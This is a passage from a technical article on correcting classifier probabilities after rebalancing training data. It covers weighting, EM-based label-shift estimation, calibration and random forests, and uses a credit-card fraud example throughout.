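| No history, oatmeal | 45% | 0.005% | 0.54% | 0.20% |
| History, no oatmeal | 5% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 26.3% |
| History, oatmeal | 5% | 26.9% | 22.1% | 13.5% |

Both fits are wrong because this model cannot match the true risks exactly. The balanced fit is much worse where the risk is high, and it ranks the last two groups in the wrong order. Its corrected risks average 2.3 percent, while 1.7 percent of people are ill.

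This happens because logistic regression gets the probabilities right on average, so cases with a probability near 0.5, where a change in the log-odds changes the probability most, influence the fit most. In the whole population, only people with a family history have a risk high enough to affect the fit much. Balancing raises everyone's log-odds by about 4, so the 90 percent without a history also start to affect it. Adding an interaction term between oatmeal and family history would make the model correct, and both columns would then match the true risks.

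### Weighting the retained examples back

Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, proposed the alternative of weighting each retained case in the loss by its class's population share divided by its sample share. For the company's balanced set, the weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for frauds and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for legitimate payments. These are the factors in the Saerens formula, applied to the loss before fitting instead of to the outputs afterwards. As in Google's click-prediction system, the weights cancel the sampling. With enough data, the fit converges to the one for the whole population, which is the better of the two in the oatmeal table.

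*The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* (1989) argues that researchers should avoid the unweighted analysis unless they really believe the logistic model, because only the weighted fit has a natural interpretation when the model is wrong. It is still the best predictor of its kind for the population.

But weighting makes the estimates less precise, and reports of how much differ widely. King and Zeng, citing earlier work, say that the differences in efficiency are not large. Scott reports that weighted estimates were about 50 percent efficient in the meningitis study, so they needed about twice as much data for the same precision, and less than 20 percent efficient in a study of brain cancer, where they needed more than five times as much. The loss of precision depends on the number of features, the strength of their effects and the ratio of the sampling rates, which was in the hundreds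 or thousands in Scott's studies.

Fithian and Hastie measured the squared bias and variance of the estimated coefficients in two simulations, each with 1,000 repetitions. In the first, 1 percent of cases were positive and the linear model was misspecified. In the second, the model was correctly specified and had 50 features. The table gives the results.

| Method | Wrong model: squared bias | Wrong model: variance | Right model: squared bias | Right model: variance |
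|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, intercept corrected | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Balanced, weighted back | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Local case-control | 0.0049 | 0.025 | 0.0037 | 0.039 |

With the wrong model, the first two methods had almost equal total errors, 0.19 and 0.18, because noise offset nearly all the benefit of weighting's robustness. With the right model, weighting had about two and a half times the total error.

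Fithian and Hastie's local case-control sampling deliberately selects cases by their features as well as their labels. A rough first model estimates each case's probability of being positive, and the method keeps the case with probability equal to the difference between its label, 0 or 1, and that estimate. A payment with an estimated fraud probability of 2 percent is kept with probability 0.02 if it is legitimate and 0.98 if it is a fraud. After fitting a logistic regression to the kept cases, the user adds the first model's coefficients to the new ones. This undoes the selection exactly because the user knows the ratio of the two classes' selection probabilities for every x. If the logistic model is right and the first model is good, the variance of the coefficients is twice that of a fit to all the data, however small the sample. In the second simulation, the sample was about 0.5 percent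 of the data.

Keeping more negatives also reduces the variance added by weighting. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* proves that, for a correct model and a large sample, correcting the log-odds never has a higher variance than weighting. When the retained negatives far outnumber the positives, both methods have the same variance as fitting the full data. The paper explains that the weighted loss divides by the sampling rate, so one retained negative that was unlikely to be sampled can dominate the fit, while the corrected likelihood uses only the logarithm of the rate.

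Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, conclude that the conventional belief in the greater robustness of weighting "is not always justified". Scott gives an example with a disease that affects 1 person in 400 and a log-odds curve that bends slightly. A straight line fitted with population weights has a slope of 1.89, which matches the true curve among people at higher risk. An unweighted line fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people has a slope of 2.61, which matches the true curve nearer the average person. Either slope may be the right one, depending on whose risk matters. With 200 sick and 200 healthy people, the weighted fit is only 16 percent efficient, and its mean squared error is larger than the unweighted fit's even when the goal is the population-weighted slope. Limiting the ratio of the weights to 10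 to 1 raises the efficiency to 70 percent.

Scott recommends routinely fitting the model both ways. If the coefficients clearly differ, the model is wrong, and the user should improve it before trusting any corrected probability. If they agree, the user can choose by the standard errors. However, a model can be wrong by too little for any test to detect reliably. Lumley (2017), in *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples*, studied such models and found that in the worst case the bias of the efficient estimator can be as large as the extra variability of the weighted one.

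## What if the class proportions in the target population are unknown?

Whoever balances a training set knows its class proportions, but those of the target population can be harder to find out. The card company may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later, and the fraud rate may have changed by then. The main contribution of Saerens and colleagues is a way to estimate the current proportions from the model's outputs on new, unlabelled cases.

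### Two alternating updates

The new cases are a mixture of the classes in unknown shares πᵢ. A good guess at the shares makes the observed features probable, so the natural estimate is the one that maximises the likelihood, the product over all new cases of Σᵢ πᵢ fᵢ(x). Nobody knows the within-class densities fᵢ, but each equals qᵢ × m_train(x) / τᵢ, and m_train(x) doesn't depend on the shares. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of N new cases is therefore

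ℓ(π) = Σₖ log Σᵢ (πᵢ / τᵢ) qᵢ(xₖ)

which contains only the model's outputs and the training shares. Saerens and colleagues maximise it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for problems in which part of the data is missing. Here the labels are missing. If they were available, the best estimate of πᵢ would be the share of cases with label i. EM starts from the training shares and repeats two steps:

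1. Expectation. Apply the Saerens formula to every new case, using the current guess at the shares. The corrected probability pᵢ(xₖ) is the expected value of the missing label.
2. Maximisation. Choose the shares that maximise Σₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(xₖ) log πᵢ and add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the slope to zero gives Σₖ pᵢ(xₖ) = λπᵢ. Summing over the classes gives λ = N.

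The new guess for each class is therefore its average corrected probability:

πᵢ (new) = (1/N) Σₖ pᵢ(xₖ)

Suppose the company's balanced model returns 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for four new payments. The first guess at the class share is 0.5, as in training, so the correction changes nothing and the four probabilities average 1.3/4 = 0.325. The second pass multiplies every payment's odds by 0.325/0.675, about 0.48, and the average falls to 0.255.

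| Raw output | Corrected with π = 0.5 | With π = 0.325 | With π = 0.255 | At convergence, π = 0.203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.813 | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.107 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Average (next guess) | 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.227 | 0.203 |

The estimated fraud rate converges to 0.203, where the average of the corrected probabilities equals the rate used to compute them. EM gives an estimated fraud rate and a corrected probability for each payment without retraining the model.

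Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, although they never saw this happen. Alexandari and colleagues showed that any maximum EM reaches is the global one. Each case adds to ℓ the logarithm of a function that is linear in the shares, so ℓ is concave. This also weakens the original paper's suggestion that users with some idea of the true shares should start EM from them. If the likelihood has a single peak, a better start saves steps but leads to the same answer. Only a starting share of zero does harm, because EM can never raise it.

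### Testing whether the proportions have changed

EM nearly always returns shares that differ a little from the training shares, even when nothing has changed. Saerens and colleagues therefore propose a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from replacing the training shares with the estimates:

2 × Σₖ log Σᵢ (π̂ᵢ / τᵢ) qᵢ(xₖ)

If the shares haven't changed and there are many cases, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one. With two classes, it exceeds 6.6 by chance about 1 percent of the time. The four payments give 0.88, which is no evidence of a change, even though the estimate moved from 50 to 20 percent. Forty payments with the same pattern of outputs would give 8.8, which is above 6.6.

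This version of the test doesn't help the card company, which already knows that far fewer than half of live payments are fraudulent. The company wants to know whether the fraud rate has changed from last month's 1 percent. To test that, it can first correct the outputs to a 1 percent fraud rate and then run the test with 0.01 as the old share.

### Estimating the proportions from a confusion matrix

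Saerens and colleagues compared EM with what was then the standard method. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier assigns each label to members of each class, and under prior shift these rates stay the same. The share of new cases that receive label i must then satisfy

share labelled i = Σⱼ P(label i | class j) × πⱼ

There is one such equation for each class. The user measures the rates on labelled data, counts the labels on the new data, and solves for the πⱼ. With two classes the solution is

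π = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the company's four-valued classifier flags every payment with a raw output of 0.9 or more, it catches 86.4 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 3.6 percent of legitimate payments. If it now flags 4.014 percent of live traffic, the estimated fraud rate is (0.04014 − 0.036)/(0.864 − 0.036), or 0.5 percent. Counting the flagged payments would give a rate about eight times as high.

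When positives are rare, the method is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the company had measured that rate as 4.0 percent instead of 3.6 percent, the estimate would have dropped to 0.02 percent, and at 4.1 percent it would have been negative.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) revived the method for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and later learned that epidemiologists had used it in 1966. They solve for the ratios πⱼ/τⱼ and prove that the estimates converge to the true ratios if prior shift holds, the training data contain every class, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the catch rate differs from the false-alarm rate. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, because the method doesn't treat its outputs as probabilities. The error bound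 shrinks as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, and worsens as the classifier's predictions for different classes become more alike. Under the same conditions, the mix of predicted labels changes if and only if the class proportions do, so a standard two-sample test on the predictions can also detect a shift.

### The original experiments

The first test is the neural-network experiment mentioned earlier, on Ringnorm, an artificial problem with 20 features. Saerens and colleagues ran it ten times, with test sets of 1,000 cases and nine different class mixes. The table shows five of the nine mixes, with all values in percent.

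| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy after confusion matrix | Accuracy with true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| 30 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| 70 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| 90 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

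Both methods bias the estimate towards the training set's 50 percent, EM less than the confusion matrix. In the middle row, where there was no shift to correct, EM lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Applying EM only when the likelihood-ratio test was significant would have prevented that loss, since the test was not significant in any of the ten runs at 50 percent. It was significant in all ten runs at every other mix.

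Saerens et al. then deliberately weakened the network by cutting its training set from 1,000 cases to 100. The average gap between its outputs and the ideal ones rose from about 0.11 to 0.20, but when the true class share was 20 percent, the EM estimate rose only from about 22 to 25 percent. Over all conditions, EM overestimated the share by 3.3 percentage points and the confusion matrix method by 6.6.

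Cutting the number of unlabelled cases from 1,000 to 100 seemed to make little difference. But these results are averages over ten runs, which hide how much single estimates vary, and a class at 20 percent is not rare. For the company's four-valued classifier at 1 percent fraud, the likelihood formula implies a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points with 100,000 live payments, which is good enough for most uses. With 1,000 payments it is 0.56 points, more than half the fraud rate. The confusion-matrix method would need about twice as many payments for the same precision, because it uses only whether a payment is flagged, not how high its output is. Both figures assume that the company knows exactly how the outputs are distributed within each class.

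Results were similar on three medical data sets. The networks learned from 50 cases per class, and the smaller class made up 20 percent of each test set.

| Data set | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy after confusion matrix | Accuracy with true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
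| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 79.1 |

Labelling every patient with the larger class would have been right 80 percent of the time, so much of the gain of eight or nine points for diabetes and liver disorders probably came from predicting that class more often.

The same happened on a larger scale in a 2001 experiment, in which Saerens and colleagues labelled the 1.4 million pixels of a satellite image with 11 kinds of land cover. A logistic regression trained on 200 pixels of each kind had an error rate of 33.6 percent. EM lowered this to 27.8 percent, close to the 27.5 percent that the true shares would have given. But the error rate rose from 32 to 76 percent on road pixels and from 25 to 49 percent on railway pixels, because the correction moved doubtful pixels to the common classes. EM also estimated the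 shares of both rare classes at twice their true values, 1.4 percent instead of 0.7 for roads and 0.4 percent instead of 0.2 for railways.

These experiments all evaluated accuracy and the estimated shares, but none measured calibration, which matters more to someone who wants probabilities. On Ringnorm, estimating a class's share at 14.7 percent when the true share is 10 percent makes the odds for every case 1.55 times too high. If the raw outputs were perfect, a case with a true probability of 30 percent would be given 40 percent.

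### How a miscalibrated model misleads EM

EM assumes the raw outputs are correct for the training data and attributes any surplus or shortage of high outputs to a change in the class proportions. If the outputs are wrong, the model's error appears as a false change in the estimated proportions.

Suppose a model trained on balanced data returns only two values, high and low. In both the training data and the target population, 80 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives get the high value, so the calibrated outputs are 0.8 and 0.2. If 10 percent of the target population is positive, the share of cases with the high output is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. If the model outputs a for the high value and 1 − a for the low one, EM models that share as (1 − a) + (2a − 1)π, where π is the proportion of positives. It estimates π as the value between 0 and 1 that brings this closest to 0.26.

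| Outputs | Equation that EM solves | Estimated share of positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (calibrated) | 0.2 + 0.6π = 0.26 | 10% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (overconfident) | 0.1 + 0.8π = 0.26 | 20% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (underconfident) | 0.3 + 0.4π = 0.26 | 0% (the solution is negative) |

The classifier's overconfidence distorts the corrected probabilities twice, through the output itself and through EM's estimate of the positive share. Among cases with the high output, 0.08/0.26 = 31 percent are positive. For the overconfident output of 0.9, the Saerens formula gives 50 percent with the correct share of 10 percent, and 69 percent with EM's share of 20 percent.

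In this example the error in the estimated share is (a − 0.8)(1 − 2π)/(2a − 1), so it grows with both the miscalibration and the distance of the true share from one half. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, derive an error of the same form for two overlapping normal distributions. They also prove that, with enough data, EM finds the true shares if the model is canonically calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues also need the confusion matrix to be invertible.

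The confusion-matrix method gives the correct answer in the example for any value of a, since (0.26 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1. Garg and colleagues explain that a confusion matrix is itself a crude calibrator, because it replaces each output with the class frequencies among the cases that receive the same label. This corrects the miscalibration but loses the difference between an output of 0.55 and one of 0.99. EM with a finer calibrator keeps that information, and in their experiments its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower.

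### Calibrating before EM

The practical advice is therefore to calibrate the model on held-out data from the training distribution and then run EM. Alexandari and colleagues tested several calibrators. Temperature scaling, a popular one for neural networks, divides all the scores that enter the softmax by one fitted number. It can soften overconfident outputs but can't fix a model that systematically favours one class. The version they preferred also adds a fitted constant to each class's score. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores.

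The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a data set of photographs in ten classes, for the strongest shift they tried, with 8,000 cases each in the held-out and target samples. The numbers are median squared errors in the estimated ratios of new to old class shares, multiplied by 10,000. The confusion-matrix column is for the version that uses predicted probabilities instead of predicted labels.

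| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 69.3 | 9.1 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 2.2 | 10.4 |

Without calibration, EM was almost nine times worse than the confusion matrix method, but with the right calibration it was nearly five times better. The constants in the calibration made the difference. This fits the theory, because EM averages the outputs over many cases, and averaging doesn't remove a systematic bias.

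Alexandari and colleagues also changed the training share τ that goes into EM, setting it to the model's average output for each class on held-out data instead of the class's share of the training labels. Suppose half of the held-out cases are frauds, but the model's fraud probabilities average 0.6 across all of them. If τ is 0.5, EM's first step moves the estimated share of frauds from 0.5 to 0.6 even when the live data have the same distribution. Setting τ to 0.6 keeps the estimate at 0.6. They prove that with enough data, this is the only choice of τ for which EM's estimate stays the same when the distribution has not changed.

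On scans for diabetic eye disease, EM after plain temperature scaling lowered accuracy when τ was set to the class shares in the labels. The drop was about 65 percentage points when half the target patients were healthy and about 92 points when 90 percent were. When τ was set to the average outputs instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. Both choices of τ gave the same results after calibration with class constants.

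### When EM makes the probabilities worse

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) ran the largest test of EM on probabilities rather than decisions, in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*. They drew training and test sets of 1,000 Reuters news stories each, with random class proportions, and ran four kinds of classifier with and without Platt scaling, except for support vector machines, which they ran only with it. The table shows the average change in each error under EM for the calibrated classifiers. The first column of changes compares EM's estimated class proportions with a simple count of predicted labels.

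| Number of classes | Error in estimated shares | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −44% | −33% | −76% |
| 5 | +13% | −10% | −20% |
| 10 | +50% | +40% | +83% |
| 20 | +133% | +92% | +222% |
| 37 | +251% | +125% | +364% |

With two classes and a calibrated model, EM improved both the estimated class proportions and the predicted probabilities, as Saerens and colleagues had hoped. Without calibration, even with two classes, it made the estimated proportions 73 percent worse and the Brier score 8 percent worse, although it improved the probabilities of random forests. With ten or more classes, it made every measure worse. Some of the largest percentage changes are relative to tiny errors, so the absolute damage is smaller than it looks. EM helped more, or hurt less, when the class proportions shifted more. Esuli and colleagues recommend it only when the classifier is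 calibrated, there are at most about five classes, and the shift is substantial.

One explanation for the harm is that EM tends to set the shares of many classes to zero. With 37 classes, it failed to converge within 1,000 iterations in 9 percent of runs with calibrated classifiers and in nearly all runs with uncalibrated logistic regression.

The number of classes may not be the cause. Alexandari and colleagues ran EM on photographs in 100 classes, and under the strongest shift its error was less than half that of the best confusion-matrix variant. But they had 7,000 to 10,000 held-out images for calibration, whereas 1,000 documents in 37 classes leave about 27 per class for both training and calibration. Platt scaling also adjusts one class's score at a time, while EM needs the whole vector of outputs to be calibrated. These problems are milder for a binary fraud model, so the two-class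 results are the relevant ones.

### Changes that are not prior shift

EM can't distinguish a change in class proportions from a change within a class. Suppose customers shop in unusual places during the holidays and the false-alarm rate rises from 3.6 to 5 percent, while fraud stays at 1 percent. The classifier flags 5.8 percent of payments, from which the confusion-matrix formula estimates a fraud rate of 2.7 percent. EM similarly attributes the additional high outputs to more fraud. It therefore raises the corrected fraud probability for every payment, even though the probabilities for the unusual payments should fall.

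The same problem arises when the training set is the unrepresentative sample. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, tested EM on training sets built by active learning, in which the current model selects the documents for people to label next. EM failed to improve the probabilities, which they attribute to how the documents were selected rather than to the size of the shift in proportions. A company that trains a model on the payments its investigators chose to examine is in a similar position.

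### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimators relax various requirements of EM. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) puts a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of proportions, on the unknown class proportions. The maximisation step then adds αⱼ − 1 to each class's expected count, where αⱼ is that class's Dirichlet parameter, so a parameter above 1 acts like extra cases of the class. The method re-estimates the parameters as it runs, and a second version processes the outputs as they arrive. Outside knowledge about the proportions also belongs in a prior like this, since a better starting point can't change EM's answer.

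Ordinary EM divides all new cases among the classes in the training data. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) extends it to target data with one additional class, as when a new type of fraud appears. The classifier's raw outputs include no probability for a class missing from its training data, so the method also has to estimate the density ratio between each known class and the new one from the features. It assumes that the logarithm of this ratio is linear in chosen functions of the features.

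Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace the repeated averaging with a pass through the cases in order of confidence. Their method first counts the predicted labels of the most confident cases. It then takes the remaining cases one at a time, corrects each with the class proportions counted so far, and adds its most probable label to the count. When the count is complete, it corrects all the cases with the resulting proportions. The method needs only the top label to be right after the correction, a weaker requirement than full calibration. It outperformed EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 under several calibrators and degrees of shift.

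In those tasks, a good model is nearly certain about most images, but fraud is harder to identify. In the company's record, 406 of the 1,000 frauds have a true fraud probability of 8.3 percent or less, so a method that counts the most probable label would treat them all as legitimate. EM adds up the probabilities instead, so it still counts such cases correctly if the model is calibrated.

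## Does the correction work for tree ensembles and synthetic oversampling?

The proofs so far apply to models that learn the true probabilities of their training data, which tree ensembles often don't. If a random forest trains on undersampled data, the correction removes most of the distortion but can leave forecasts wrong by a fifth or more. After duplication, class weights or SMOTE, the correction can turn fairly good probabilities into bad ones.

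### Class proportions and the shape of a tree

A decision tree algorithm splits the training cases on one feature at a time, using the feature that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positives in a group. It is zero when the group contains only one class and largest at p = 0.5.

Theorem 3 in Elkan's paper covers impurity functions of the form (p(1 − p))^α, times a constant. Suppose a share b of the training cases is positive and a feature takes the values v. After a split on that feature, the average impurity is

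Σᵥ P(v) × [P(positive | v) × P(negative | v)]^α

By Bayes' rule, P(positive | v) = b × P(v | positive) / P(v), and the same holds for negatives with 1 − b. Substituting both gives

[b(1 − b)]^α × Σᵥ P(v)^(1 − 2α) × [P(v | positive) × P(v | negative)]^α

The factor in front of the sum is the same for every feature, so it can't affect which feature the tree picks. Rebalancing doesn't change P(v | positive) or P(v | negative), but it does change P(v), the share of all cases with value v. That term disappears only when α is one half. A tree that uses √(p(1 − p)) therefore picks the same feature at any class proportions, apart from noise caused by random deletion. The Gini index has α = 1, so a tree that uses it can pick a different feature after rebalancing.

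Suppose the card company's tree can split on either of two warning signs. The narrow sign appears in 40 percent of frauds and 1 percent of legitimate payments. The broad sign appears in 90 percent of frauds and 20 percent of legitimate payments. The table shows how much of the original impurity remains after each split.

| Split on | Gini, 1% fraud | Gini, balanced | √(p(1 − p)), any proportions |
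|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sign | 89% | 77% | 83% |
| Broad sign | 97% | 51% | 71% |

With the Gini index, the tree splits first on the narrow sign in the natural data and on the broad sign in the balanced data. With the square root, it splits first on the broad sign in both.

Elkan concludes that rebalancing has little influence on how trees grow, because the common impurity functions are all similar. He cites experiments in which the square-root criterion gave somewhat smaller unpruned trees that were sometimes more accurate and never much less accurate. The example above shows that similar impurity functions can still favor different splits when a rare, reliable sign competes with a common, vague one. Class weights have the same kind of effect, since *Asymmetric Impurity Functions, Class Weighting, and Optimal Splits for Binary Classification Trees* (2019) proves that weighting the classes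 is equivalent to applying a particular transformation to the impurity function. Pruning is much more sensitive to class proportions than growing, so Elkan advises against pruning a tree used to estimate probabilities and recommends smoothing the estimates at its leaves.

A tree with a different shape can still give correct probabilities, because the correction only has to recover the share of positives in each leaf's region of the feature space.

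### Correcting the leaves of a single tree

In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) build the correction into the leaf. If a leaf holds λₚ positives and λₙ negatives, the usual estimate is λₚ / (λₚ + λₙ). Their corrected estimate is

λₚ / (λₚ + oλₙ)

where o is the ratio of positives to negatives in the training set divided by the same ratio in the population, which makes it the weight ratio w. A leaf of the company's balanced tree with 27 frauds and 3 legitimate payments gets 27 / (27 + 297), or 8.3 percent. They warn against computing o from the shares of positives. For the company that would give 0.5/0.01 = 50 instead of 99, and the leaf's estimate would be 15 percent.

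Small leaves need smoothing, and the order of smoothing and correction matters. Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary case of each class, and Weiss and Provost's corrected version is (λₚ + 1) / (λₚ + oλₙ + 2). In the earlier example of a pattern with a 2.9 percent fraud rate, undersampling could leave a leaf with 3 frauds and no legitimate payments. The plain estimate for that leaf is 1, and Weiss and Provost's formula gives 4/5. If the company instead smooths the raw leaf to 4/5 and then divides the odds by 99, it gets 3.9 percent, which is much closer to the true rate, because the imaginary legitimate payment then counts 99 times, as a real one would.

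Weiss and Provost tested the plain corrected estimate on 26 data sets, using unpruned C4.5 trees trained on balanced data and tested on data with the natural class proportions. Correcting the leaf estimates lowered the error rate by 10.6 percent on average and by 18.2 percent on the 13 most skewed data sets. It raised the error rate on only one of the 26.

The correction did not make balanced training the best choice, though. They also varied the share of positives from 2 to 95 percent while holding the size of the training set fixed. On the 12 most skewed data sets, the balanced mix was never among the best by error rate, even with corrected leaves. On one of these, a task of recognising the letter A, the balanced tree had an error rate of 9.8 percent uncorrected and 5.4 percent corrected, against 2.8 percent for a tree trained on the natural mix. By AUC, the balanced mix was among the best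 for 19 of the 26 data sets. These tests measure classification and ranking, so they give little evidence of how accurate the corrected probabilities were.

### Random forests after undersampling

Random forests are often said to be well calibrated compared with other methods, a claim that Shaker (2025) examined in *Random Forest Calibration*. Dal Pozzolo, Johnson and colleagues (2015) tested the undersampling formula on a random forest, a support vector machine and a boosted model, with favourable results.

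Phelps and colleagues tested the formula more strictly by checking whether corrected forests forecast the right total number of fires. Each cell in their data covers 10 by 10 kilometres of Alberta's Lac La Biche region for one day, and people started a wildfire in only 0.06 percent of the training cells. They trained forests of 500 trees on the years 1996 to 2011, corrected the outputs and summed them over 2012 to 2016. They varied the share of cells without a fire that they kept, from 1 to 10 percent, and how many of the 15 features each tree could consider at a split. Neither setting should affect the expected number of fires, but the largest forecast was more than 40 percent above the smallest.

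Forests trained on the same years give different forecasts. A change in the number of fires between earlier and later years would explain a gap between forecast and outcome, but not these differences. In simulated data with 2 percent positives and known probabilities, the highest average forecast was still nearly 20 percent above the lowest, and almost all the average forecasts were too high.

These errors are much smaller than the one the formula removes. The company's uncorrected outputs forecast 12,515 frauds when there are 1,000, while a corrected forest that is 20 percent too high forecasts 1,200. The formula therefore improves on the raw outputs, but the remaining error may still be too large for someone who has to staff a fire service.

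### Two sources of error in the corrected forest

Forecasts rose with the number of features considered at each split. When trees can choose from more features, they tend to pick the same ones, so they agree more often and the forest's average lies closer to 0 or 1. Phelps and colleagues compared forests that considered 2 and 10 features, with a sampling rate of 3 percent. Before correction, the average outputs were virtually identical. After it, the second forest's average was 4.9 percent higher. The extremes show why:

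| Features considered | Highest output, raw | Odds | Highest output, corrected | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.952 | 19.8 | 0.373 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 61.5 | 0.649 | 1.8 |

The second forest's odds are about three times the first's both before and after the correction, but the difference in probability grows from 3 percentage points to 28.

Phelps and colleagues blame the formula's nonlinear curve, which bends upwards. If one forest gives two payments raw outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9, both forests average 0.7, but after correction at a sampling rate of 3 percent their averages are 7.5 and 12.1 percent.

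At least one of the forests was miscalibrated before the correction, so the curve alone didn't cause the gap between their corrected averages. If both had been calibrated on the undersampled data, both corrected averages would have matched the true share of positives, by the two-class proof given earlier. A sharper calibrated model gives lower raw outputs to the many negatives in the population, which offsets the bend in the curve, but these two forests had the same raw average. The correction then greatly magnified a small error near 1.

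Forecasts also rose with the sampling rate, which points to the individual trees. Phelps and colleagues grew single trees on a million simulated cases until every leaf was pure, without any undersampling, and compared the average prediction on new data with the average true probability:

| Positives in the data | Average prediction ÷ average true probability |
|---|---|
| 49.8% | 1.00 |
| 30.5% | 1.04 |
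| 16.0% | 1.11 |
| 6.1% | 1.19 |
| 2.1% | 1.23 |
| 0.2% | 1.16 |

The trees overpredicted the rare class by up to 23 percent, while much of the literature claims the opposite. Keeping more negatives makes the training set more skewed, so the trees overpredict more, and the formula can't remove the excess because it corrects only for the sampling rate. Phelps and colleagues don't explain where this bias comes from. It was at most 4 percent when the simulated features followed a normal distribution, and again up to 23 percent when they followed a lognormal one.

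The evidence for this explanation is weaker outside the simulations. On the wildfire data, a version with 11 features reversed the relation with the sampling rate, and an implementation in another programming language forecast far fewer fires when each split considered few features. At a sampling rate of 0.1 percent, some forecasts were more than twice the observed total. The number of features had an effect in every configuration they tried. They advise abandoning the formula for forests and fitting a calibrator to labelled data.

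### What theorists can prove about corrected forests

Proofs exist for simpler forests. In *Infinite random forests for imbalanced classification tasks*, Mayala, Wintenberger and colleagues (2024) draw a separate sample from each class for every tree, without replacement, and apply the prior correction to the average over all possible samples. They prove that, when each "tree" copies the label of the nearest sampled case, the corrected output converges to the true posterior. In most cases it also has lower variance than the same method without balancing.

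Mayala, Scornet and colleagues (2025) extend this in *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests* to trees that repeatedly pick a feature at random and cut its range in half. A forest trained on rebalanced data is biased, and the correction removes the bias. When the imbalance is strong, the corrected forest also has lower variance than a forest trained on the original data. Their experiments suggest that the variance results also hold for standard forests.

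These results don't contradict the wildfire forecasts. In both papers the trees divide the feature space without using the labels, whereas a standard tree chooses splits that separate frauds from legitimate payments. The result for halving trees also requires the number of cases in each leaf to grow without limit as the data grow, but Phelps and colleagues split until every leaf was pure. Nobody has proved that the correction is right for the forests people usually train.

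### When copies don't count

For a balanced random forest, the card company's correction factor is 63 if we count each sampled case once, as Phelps and colleagues do, and 99 if we count every copy. Which factor is right depends on the trees' leaves.

If a leaf holds many cases, its value is a frequency in which a fraud drawn twice counts twice, so the correction factor is 99. If each leaf holds one distinct case, the tree behaves much like the nearest-neighbour rule above, and drawing a case twice changes nothing. The 1,000 draws from each class contain about 632 distinct frauds and 995 distinct legitimate payments. The raw odds are therefore 632/995 of what they would be with 1,000 distinct cases of each, and the factor becomes 99 × 632/995, or about 63.

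Phelps and colleagues' count suits the fully grown trees they studied, as long as repeated observations don't much affect where the trees split. It would be wrong for forests with large leaves. Mayala, Wintenberger and colleagues avoid having to choose by drawing without replacement, which makes the two counts equal.

The same reasoning has larger consequences for other balancing methods. The table shows the factor by which each treatment should multiply the odds in the company's forest in the two extreme cases.

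| What the company does | Many cases per leaf | One distinct case per leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Undersamples to balance, then grows a forest | 99 | 99 |
| Grows a balanced random forest | 99 | 63 |
| Repeats each fraud 99 times | 99 | 1.6 |
| Weights frauds by 99 | 99 | 1 |

With 99 copies of a fraud in the data, its chance of appearing in a tree's bootstrap sample rises from 0.632 to almost 1, a factor of 1.6. A weight changes neither which cases are in the sample nor the value of a pure leaf, so it can only affect the splits.

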